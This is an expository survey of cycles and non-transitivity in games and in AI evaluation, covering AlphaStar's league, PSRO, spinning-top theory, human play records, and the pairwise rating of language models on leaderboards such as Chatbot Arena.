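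The payoff matrix of the full league suggests that the design worked as intended. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 included main agents alone. Some of that difference arises because far more triples include an exploiter. But recent main agents also beat older ones consistently, and the league's equilibrium gave little weight to old players, so the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a separate analysis of 888 players from the league, also found that main agents were generally stronger than league exploiters and that many specialised exploiters formed a separate group.

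Smaller projects have copied the idea. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single racing agent against about 55 of its own past versions and 20 fixed opponents. Four of the fixed opponents learned only to minimise lap times and so ignore other racers, which makes them aggressive and risky to race against. The other 16 are snapshots of four agents that trained together. Agents that train together learn to coordinate, but this coordination fails with unfamiliar opponents, which is one reason to include opponents from outside the agent's own training.

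### A comparison on Street Fighter

AlphaStar used enormous computing power, so its success doesn't show how population methods compare with an ordinary amount. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a comparison on the fighting game Street Fighter II. The comparison first appeared in 2024 as part of the FightLadder benchmark. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu. All methods used the same learning algorithm and started from a network that had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

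In independent learning, the two players train against each other's current versions. A variant, two-timescale learning, makes one player learn much more slowly than the other. For each method, the table gives the highest Elo rating of any agent on each side of the screen. It also shows how often the best agent lost to a new agent trained only to exploit it.

| Method | Training steps per side | Best Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
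|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | about 50 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | about 250 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | about 170 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | about 640 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

PSRO and the league had clearly higher Elo ratings than the other methods, but the amount of training varied widely, with the league getting nearly 14 times as many steps as independent learning. Independent learning ran until its ratings stopped rising, so more training would probably not have closed its gap with the top two. The league's advantage over PSRO on the left side, however, could be due to its longer training. Training against a population also does not guarantee higher ratings, since fictitious self-play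 had over five times as much training as independent learning and ended up with about the same ratings.

At this scale, training against a population raised the agents' ratings but did not make them robust. Every method produced agents that lost at least 88% of their games to an exploiter, and the differences between methods were mostly within the margin of error. On the left side, the league's best agent was rated 420 points above PSRO's but was almost as easy to exploit. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

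### Language models as the oracle

A language model can serve as the oracle by writing the new agent as a program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) keeps the PSRO loop but replaces reinforcement learning with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 20 iterations calculates the equilibrium of the existing programs and puts the code of the programs in it, or a summary of that code, into a prompt. The model then writes a program to beat that mixture. If the program loses on average, the model can revise it up to ten times. Another version uses AlphaEvolve, which evolves many variants of a program in parallel.

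They tested the method in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. Random play breaks even on average, so a good score requires detecting patterns in the opponent's moves. The table shows the average score per match and the average loss to the most damaging opponent.

| Player | Average score | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, revising with opponents' code | 160 | 38 |
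| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 165 | 16 |
| Language model that predicts each move | 201 | 46 |

AlphaEvolve searched harder for a best response and produced a safer player that won less. This fits the aim of PSRO, because weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium and the oracle is no longer rewarded for exploiting them.

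The written programs did far better than ordinary PSRO with neural networks, but that baseline was weak and did worse than random play. Contextual regret minimisation, an older method that learns by self-play, beat both versions of the new method on both measures. The main advantage of the programs is that people can read them. Gemini's training data may also have included some of the competition strategies, which would make this game an easy test for it.

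*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite PSRO itself. The model designs two rules for mixing the population, one for choosing training opponents and one for evaluating the result. Separating them makes sense because the mixture that best trains a new agent may not be the hardest to exploit.

In both of these systems the language model's weights stay fixed. SPIRAL, a 2025 system, updates them by having a model play multi-turn zero-sum language games. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improves general problem-solving as well as play. But SPIRAL trains by self-play rather than against a growing population, so it doesn't have past opponents to guard against forgetting, as AlphaStar did.

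## How common cycles are in real games

How large a training population needs to be depends on how many cycles the game contains. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that in games people enjoy playing, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, middling strategies form many cycles, while the best and worst form few. If height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength, these games have the shape of a spinning top.

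"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that a game worth playing must reward practice, so that experienced players usually beat beginners, and must offer several styles of play that counter one another. Strong players learn to handle every style, so results at the top depend mostly on skill. The spinning top narrows at the bottom, which represents strategies designed to lose, because few of them lose to everyone.

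### Why long cycles must exist

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that games with many moves can contain enormous cycles. They construct strategies that identify themselves to each other:

1. Each strategy has an identity number, and all of them share a table of who should beat whom.
2. During the opening, each strategy spells out its number through its choice of moves.
3. Each strategy reads its opponent's number and looks up their result in the table.
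4. The two play out the rest of the game to produce that result, with the loser cooperating.

Suppose each player in a game can send n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss both remain possible. Then for any table of wins, draws and losses between 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce those results. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, which is enough for any 47 by 47 table. A single round of rock-paper-scissors allows no signalling because the first move ends the game.

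Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. To construct it, the two players divide the board into halves of 180 points each and leave the centre point empty. Each player fills one half, and the order in which they place their stones encodes their strategy. There are 180! possible orders, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either takes the centre and wins or resigns, depending on an agreed table of which strategy beats which. If the table arranges the strategies in a loop, they form the cycle. In ten minutes of StarCraft, at 60 tiny actions per second, a player could send 36,000 bits this way.

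People do not play like the strategies in this construction, which ignore the contest until they have exchanged numbers, after which one may lose on purpose. The construction also works for any table, including a perfectly ordered one. It therefore proves that the rules allow long cycles, but not that players trying to win produce them.

Czarnecki and colleagues also provided more direct evidence about the shape by recomputing the tic-tac-toe bound for players who search a fixed number of moves ahead. The bound fell rapidly as the search got deeper. This calculation covers all such strategies rather than a sample, but it measures only the room left for signalling, and strong players could still form cycles in other ways.

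### Nash clustering

Nash clustering measures the shape of a game from its payoff matrix. The first cluster contains every agent with positive weight in the population's Nash equilibrium. The method then removes those agents, computes the equilibrium of the rest to get the second cluster, and repeats until no agents remain. A cluster's position in this order indicates its strength, and its size indicates how much cycling occurs at that strength.

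Suppose a population has a champion that beats everyone, three agents in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and a beginner that loses to everyone. They form three clusters of sizes 1, 3 and 1, which is the shape of a small spinning top. In a transitive population without ties, every cluster would contain one agent.

An agent in a later cluster can still beat some agents in an earlier one. The guarantee is only that the earlier cluster as a whole never has negative relative population performance against the later one.

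If a training population contains a complete cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster, so it is an improvement. The cluster's equilibrium mixture does not lose on average to any agent in the same cluster or a weaker one, because the equilibrium calculation included them all. An agent that beats every member of the cluster also beats any mixture of them, including this one, so it must come from a stronger cluster.

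Czarnecki and colleagues use this result to explain why varied opponents of similar strength help, as in AlphaStar's league. However, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) that the guarantee applies only to the next agent. If that agent comes from a cluster that the population barely covers, the one after it may not be an improvement.

Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycling, because two agents that always draw with each other and beat everyone else share a cluster without forming a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, which they acknowledge can make the top look wider than necessary.

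### A thousand agents per game

Czarnecki and colleagues tested their hypothesis on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so they had to sample strategies.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" generated 2,000 agents for each board game from two standard search methods. Most used alpha-beta search, looking up to nine moves ahead. The others used Monte Carlo tree search, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations before each move. Each setting had 50 versions with different random seeds. About 1,000 agents per game remained after those with identical results were removed. An agent with a fixed seed always plays the same way, so two games per pair, one from each side, gave exact results. For StarCraft,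 the paper used the payoff matrix of AlphaStar's league.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest agents. In 3×3 Go, however, even the strongest clusters contained several agents, partly because the board is symmetric.

A simulation of learning came next, starting with a population of the k weakest agents. At each step, the weakest available agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest agent. Picking the weakest such agent imitates training methods in which a small improvement is enough.

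Small populations cycled in all of these games. Larger ones became stronger before they stopped improving. Above a critical size, the population reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. The theorem about clusters does not guarantee this, because it requires the new agent to beat every member of the population, not just the average.

Artificial games behaved differently. A population of one was enough in an additive game, while no population size prevented cycling in the disc game. In a version of Blotto with 10 units and 5 fields, the clusters kept growing up to the strongest strategies. The fields are interchangeable, so any rearrangement of a good division of troops is just as good, and a player must mix the rearrangements evenly to avoid being exploitable. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games like these may pose problems that matter little for the games people play.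 If so, success on Blotto, one of the two games Balduzzi and colleagues used to compare training methods, may be a poor guide to success in other games.

The hypothesis could also explain why some training systems need less variety than others. Agents that search ahead, or that begin by imitating people, start at a higher skill level. Fewer styles of play remain at that level, so a smaller population can cover them.

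### How the sample affects the shape

The experiment's weak point is its choice of agents. Of the 2,000 generated for each board game, 900 were search programs that tried to lose, so the narrow bottom is due in large part to including them. Search depth is also a scale of strength, so varying it gives the population a strong overall order from the start.

The sampling method can also narrow the top. In tic-tac-toe, a nine-move search reaches the end of every game and never needs a random move, so all 50 versions of that agent play identically, and removing duplicates leaves only one. At lower search depths, the random seeds produce many different agents of similar strength.

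AlphaStar's league has a different bias. Its agents all tried to win, but the later ones trained to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend against the later ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their StarCraft result describes the agents AlphaStar's training produced, and not necessarily the game itself.

Random numbers can produce the same spinning-top shape. In one model by Czarnecki and colleagues, each agent has a strength drawn from a normal distribution, and each pair's result is the difference in strength plus random noise. Most agents are of middling strength, so they have many near-equals to form cycles with. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this as a simple model of real games, but it also means that a spinning top may only show where the sampled agents are concentrated.

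Counting cycles of three agents has a similar problem. Each cycle an agent belongs to includes one opponent it beats and one that beats it, so its number of cycles cannot exceed its wins multiplied by its losses. Among 100 agents, one that beats 95 others and loses to 4 can belong to at most 380 cycles, while one that beats 50 and loses to 49 can belong to as many as 2,450. A plot of cycles against win rate therefore has to taper at both ends.

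The sample could also miss cycles that include the strongest agents, because none of the search programs had trained to exploit a particular opponent. The attacker that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat. Varying the search depth is unlikely to produce an agent like that.

### Records of human play

Records of human games avoid the problem of an artificial sample of players. Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players in chess and StarCraft II. Sanjaya and colleagues instead divided chess players into rating bands and treated each band as one agent. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) did the same for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

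| Study | Game | Records | What counts as an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | Chess | 4.7 million games | a player | transitive for pairs with more than 80 games |
| Bertrand and colleagues | StarCraft II | 1.7 million games | a player | less clearly transitive, even above 200 games |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | Chess | over 1 billion games | a rating band | most cycling at ratings of 1300 to 1700 |
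| Li and colleagues | Xiangqi | over 10,000 games | a rating band | most cycling at middling ratings |

Bertrand and colleagues fitted a single disc to the results and checked whether it was transitive. They concluded that chess and StarCraft are both transitive, chess more so. Their chess data came from Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among players this close to the top, so the chess result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test its claim about mid-level players.

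A single disc also shows only the largest pattern in the data, so a strong overall order can hide a cycle among a few players.

Keeping only pairs with many games removes noisy results, as intended, but it also leaves fewer closed loops of pairs in which a cycle could appear. If the remaining pairs form no loops, ratings can fit their results exactly. Chess may therefore look more orderly above 80 games because there is less noise or because there are fewer loops. Missing pairs cannot fully explain such order, because Bertrand and colleagues also found a transitive disc in the complete payoff matrices for Go and AlphaStar from the spinning-top study.

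Sanjaya and colleagues can examine the middle of the rating range because their data cover all of it. They sampled 120,000 games per month from Lichess and averaged the results between each pair of rating bands, with each band playing both White and Black. The peak between 1300 and 1700 appeared in every year from 2013 to 2020, and also in 2019 data from FICS, another site. In a simulation of learning like the one above, populations of 50 or more converged. The largest clusters were never much bigger than 50.

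But rating bands cannot reveal cycles between individual styles. A 1500-rated player may keep losing to one kind of opening, but averaging over everyone with a similar rating hides this. A cycle between bands means that one whole band has a losing record against another, possibly lower-rated, band.

Noise can easily produce such a result. Two bands 10 points apart should split their games about 51.4% to 48.6%, ignoring draws. Distinguishing that from an even match would take roughly 3,300 games with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The cycle count treats any average above zero as a win, however small the margin or the number of games.

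The method may also narrow the ends of the top. When two rating bands have no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues fill in the result that Elo predicts. These predictions are additive, so they cannot form cycles by themselves, and they are probably needed most often at very high and very low ratings, where players are scarce.

Cycling peaks at the ratings that most players have. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be why many players get stuck there, since they have to learn to beat many different styles before they can move up. But the researchers compared the distributions of players and cycles and did not follow anyone's progress. Chess sites also tend to give every newcomer the same starting rating, which would gather players around it even without cycles.

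Noise is a bigger concern for Xiangqi. With 50 rating bands, for example, 10,000 games would provide only about eight per pair of bands. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, estimates of intransitivity needed more data to reach the true value in cyclic games than in ordered ones, so sparse records are least reliable for the games with the most cycling.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three saved versions of an AlphaZero program that learned Xiangqi by self-play. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third apparently beat the first 63% of the time (the text names the wrong player for this result). Each pair played at least 100 games. The 54% result is the weakest evidence for the cycle, because it would take about 420 games to distinguish it from an even match.

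After about 115,000 training steps in Xiangqi, the equilibrium over the AlphaZero versions gave them almost equal weight, so no recent version had clearly replaced the others. In a population trained with PSRO, the latest agents received most of the weight. Agents trained to exploit each program won 8% of their games against the PSRO program and 26% against AlphaZero. This suggests that training against varied opponents helped, although the almost equal weights could also mean that the AlphaZero versions were close in strength.

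None of these studies directly tests the middle of the spinning top. That would require a group of middling players who had each played the others hundreds of times, and online matchmaking rarely produces such data.

### The same agent in a different pool

Researchers can test how much cycles matter, even without a good count of them, by changing the opponents and seeing whether the ranking changes. Repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which programs try to predict each other's moves, is a convenient game for this test.

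*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark of 43 competition programs that Hennes and colleagues later used to test players written by a language model. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. A program's score is its wins minus its losses over 1,000 rounds. The table shows six of the ten best programs by a combined measure, which is a program's average score minus its loss to its worst opponent.

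| Program | Average score | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Mod1bot | 203 | 90 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |

Phasenbott has the third-highest average of the ten but the largest loss to a single opponent, so it would do badly in a pool full of that opponent. Greenberg leads on both measures, but only five programs do worse than Greenberg against every opponent. Each of the other 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against some opponent, so Greenberg could lose its lead in a sufficiently lopsided pool.

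A fixed pool also misses weaknesses that none of its members can exploit. Lanctot and colleagues trained new agents to beat each program, and on average the program's worst loss within the pool was only about three quarters of what the new agents won from it. An agent's ability to exploit opponents also depends on which ones it trained against. A learning agent that trained against all 43 programs averaged 220 points per match. When it trained against 33 of them, it averaged only 120 to 130 against the other ten.

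*Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that explicitly changes the pool of agents. The study compared 54 agents of 18 types, from simple rules to neural networks, in 500-round matches, and repeated the tournament with ten random seeds. Versions of a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier rounds and predicts the opponent's next move, took the top three places.

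In a smaller pool of 19 agents, however, a reinforcement learning agent came first with an average of 3,985 points, far ahead of the recurrent network's 933. The rank correlation between the two pools was 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The recurrent network did well largely by exploiting predictable opponents, but it also came first, by uncertain margins, in a pool of nine agents that left out the easiest targets.

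Deng and colleagues counted 177 cycles of three in the 19-agent pool, after merging two agents of the same type. The resulting 18 types form 816 triples, and about 204 of these would be cycles if coin flips decided which type beats which. The strength of the cycles is therefore more informative than their number. In the strongest cycle, every agent beats the next by at least 37 points per match. If both sides played at random, the average margin over ten matches would typically be off by about 6 points, so this cycle is probably real. The smallest margin in the tenth-strongest cycle is about 16 points, and the remaining 167 cycles are no stronger, so some of them could be noise.

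The choice of ranking method matters in this pool too. The agent that plays at random came seventh of the 18 types by total score, but α-Rank gave it the largest share, 11.2%, ahead of the reinforcement learning agent's 9.9%. Random play does not exploit other agents, but it avoids heavy losses, which makes it hard for another agent to replace in α-Rank's simulated evolution.

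## Pairwise ratings of language models

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer, so a fixed test can't easily score the replies. It is much simpler to ask someone which of two replies is better. The answer has the same form as a chess result, and by 2021 researchers had begun computing Elo ratings from such choices. Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), whose votes go back to April 2023, made the practice well known. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes then gives each language model one score. Other leaderboards replace the human voter with a language model or with the rules of a game.

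### Models that play and models that answer

When two models play chess, each responds to the other's moves. As with any game-playing agents, a cycle then means that each model's play works well against the next one's. On Chatbot Arena, each model answers the prompt alone and would give the same answer whichever model it was compared with. A cycle there has to come from the judge or from the mix of prompts.

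The mix can produce a cycle even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three models rank as follows on three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Maths | C | A | B |

If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B on two thirds of prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. If 60% of prompts are about coding and 20% are about each of the others, A beats B on 80% of prompts, B beats C on 80%, and A beats C on 60%. Changing the mix of prompts removes the cycle, even though the models and the judge stay the same.

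### Match order

Early leaderboards updated Elo ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. Chess players improve and decline, so their recent games should count for more, but a released language model usually stays the same, and its votes arrive in no meaningful order. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the results and recalculated the ratings. When one model won 60% of the matches, the ratings were stable. When the models were nearly even, the order of the matches could determine which one ranked higher, especially with a large update constant K.

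They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles of the votes. A more direct solution is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, so that their order has no effect. Chatbot Arena now does this, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), so its scores use Elo's scale but not Elo's update rule.

Boubdir and colleagues also report that Elo ratings don't always preserve transitivity, but this is not evidence of cycles. In one of their simulations, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K = 1, A finished 20 points below B, even after averaging over 100 shuffles. With K = 16, A finished 7 points above B, which is the right gap for a 51% win rate. The ratings hadn't had time to settle with K = 1, because B gained points from C straight away while A could gain them only from B. A and C never played each other, and the study's human votes covered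 three pairings among four models that also formed no closed loop, so neither the simulation nor the votes could have shown a cycle.

### Cycles in a model's judgments

Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge often compare every model with one fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that results against one opponent predict results against the others.

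Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's prompts and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. Each row of the table shows how often the judge's preferences among a different trio of models' answers to the same prompt were non-transitive.

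| First against second model | Second against third model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | Clear gap | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear gap | Close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Close | Clear gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Close | Close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance, since coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. On over 96% of prompts, it changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders then leaves a preference close to 50%, so a tiny difference determines the winner. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on prompts where position didn't affect its choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo applies different criteria to different pairs. Both judges date from the early years of chatbots, so these rates may not apply to current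 models.

Better prompts did not help much. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties also increased the number of cycles.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats judges' cycles mainly as random errors to filter out, but concedes that real cycles can occur when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that noise around a single ranking can't explain all the inconsistency in models' choices. But its test uses the stricter kind of order that Shah and colleagues assume, and choices can violate that order without forming a cycle.

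The cycles on individual prompts largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all prompts. They found no cycles among the 1,140 possible triples of 20 models, though a few appeared when they showed each pair of answers in only one random order.

The choice of baseline still mattered, because a population without cycles isn't necessarily additive. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude is the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. On average, only 61% of models had the same position in a pair of the resulting rankings, though closely matched models can also swap places by chance.

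Their remedy is a round robin followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting order with Chatbot Arena's human votes using Kendall's correlation, which reflects the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so the published correlations correspond to these numbers of disagreements:

| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction for answer length | 35 | 30 |
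| With a correction for answer length | 17 | 13 |

Comparing every model with every other in a round robin improved the rankings, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers improved them far more. Choosing opponents by a kind of binary search gave nearly the same rankings as the round robin with fewer comparisons. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about 5 comparisons this way, instead of 19.

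A leaderboard may need a single list even when a judge's results contain cycles. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) fits one disc to the log-odds, sorts the models by their direction from the centre, and calculates where to start the list. When one disc fits the results exactly, this gives the most likely order, even if there are cycles. The paper tests the method on 3,600 small tables of judges' preferences, each with seven models and five questions. On average, one disc captured 89% of the squared size of the log-odds. However, many of the cycles could be noise because each table has only five questions.

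### Language models playing games

Comparing models through games keeps a judge's taste from affecting the result. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models from early 2026 play chess, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They eliminate other players at night, and during the day all the survivors debate and vote on whom to expel.

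Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. A model was counted as beating another whenever it got a better result in the same game. In the full data these wins formed no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games averaged about two cycles, while samples as large as the original data averaged 0.05, so the cycles in the small samples were mostly noise.

| Model | Elo rating | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|
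| Gemini 3 Pro | 151 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 |

Two voting rules and an equilibrium rating gave the same order as Elo. The voting rules had to agree with each other, because both return the strict order whenever one exists. Elo's agreement is more informative, since Elo can reverse a strict order when the margins are uneven. But the order only describes averages over roles and teammates, so a model could be the favourite against another overall and still do worse as a werewolf.

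A model's overall rank in poker can be a poor guide to how it does against a particular opponent. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and the ranking depended on total winnings. GPT-5 mini came last of ten by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its total came from large wins against weak players such as GPT-5 mini, against which it had a 90% win rate. Someone choosing a model to play against Gemini 3 Pro would need the pairwise results.

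The order also changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker, while GPT-5.2 came first in poker, third in Werewolf and fourth in chess. A combined rating would depend on how much weight each game received.

### Copied prompts

When a leaderboard rates language models by comparing their answers, each type of prompt counts in proportion to how often it appears. Adding copies of some prompts can therefore reverse a ranking, as copied tasks did in an earlier example.

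Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, address this by extending Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium, to a game with three players:

- The "king" chooses a model and wants its answer to win.
- The "rebel" chooses a model and wants the king's answer to lose. It also gets the lowest possible score for choosing the same model as the king.
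- The prompt player chooses a prompt and scores more when the two answers differ clearly in quality.

A model's rating is the average amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium, so the best models score zero, as in Nash averaging. But this game can have many equilibria, and choosing the one with the most evenly spread weights would give copies of a prompt extra influence. Liu, Gemp and colleagues therefore measure spread in a way that counts prompts with identical results as one.

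The researchers tested the method on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark designed to distinguish between strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first under both Elo and equilibrium ratings. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. With 250 copies, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500.

Without the added copies, the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a few models moving by one or two places. The equilibrium therefore mainly protects against a distorted set of prompts. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies shifted the ratings only gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first, but this is weak evidence of its quality because it was also the judge, and language models may favour their own answers. Filling in the payoff table took about 544,000 judgments for just 17 models.

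A simulation by Liu, Gemp and colleagues suggests that the choice of rating could also influence which models developers build. They represented each model as a list of skills and repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, successive models specialised in the skill the prompts tested most, whereas with equilibrium ratings they improved across a broader range of skills.

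Repeated prompts can, however, reflect what users need. If a third of users want help with emails, a leaderboard for those users should give emails a third of the weight. Equilibrium ratings ignore how common each kind of prompt is and concentrate on the prompts that best separate the strongest models. They are more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses than to a user choosing a model for typical requests.

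### Near-identical models on Chatbot Arena

Copies of models can also shift ratings, as in the earlier example where extra copies of one agent changed how the others ranked. Chatbot Arena has many near-copies because companies release several sizes and versions of each model. Tang and colleagues had already rejected the additive rating model for Chatbot Arena's votes, but their test didn't show how much the error matters.

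*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes on 129 models, collected up to August 2024. It found that votes between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their matches, excluding ties, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

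A likely reason is that two versions of one model differ in only a few details, so the better version wins more consistently. Unrelated models differ in many ways, and which differences matter depends on the voter's taste. Related models also tie more often, presumably because voters sometimes see no difference between them.

This error barely affects the ranking. Correcting for it changed ratings by 2.2 Elo points on average and by at most 8, partly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Cycles mattered even less. Rating systems with several numbers per model, including one that can represent cycles, improved predictions of new votes by at most 0.02% and did worse on pairs of models that had not been compared before. For this population, one score per model orders the models about as well as more complicated systems do.

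A model's rating is less reliable for predicting a particular match. A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should compare them directly. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the two would typically measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents would leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many were collected.

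Other criticisms concern where the votes come from. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others that documented uneven sampling of models and private testing before release. Voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers also biases the ratings, and Chatbot Arena has a version of its ranking that adjusts for style. *Leaderboard Hacking* describes attacks that greatly improve many models' positions, and argues that even honestly run leaderboards are vulnerable if they use the Bradley-Terry model. A rating system that allows for cycles would not by itself prevent biased or manipulated votes.

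### Ratings for agents that use computers

Newer leaderboards apply the same method to AI agents that carry out tasks. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare finished work such as documents, videos and web pages. The model compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as ties. The scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit to these results.

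*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) rates agents that operate a desktop computer. A user submits a task, two agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual computers, and a judge compares the results without knowing which agent produced them. An agent can be a single model or a team of models, but it receives one strength score either way. The leaderboard regularly refits its ratings to all the votes and also shows an Elo-style rating that updates as soon as a vote arrives.

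Two features of this design would matter if the agents' results were not additive. First, the system schedules more pairings with uncertain outcomes, so the schedule is unbalanced, and different schedules can then lead to different ratings. Second, agents that leave the leaderboard still affect it through their old matches, so an agent's rating could depend partly on opponents that are no longer listed. Kovuru and Jannu use only simulated and illustrative numbers, so their paper provides no evidence on whether computer-using agents form cycles.
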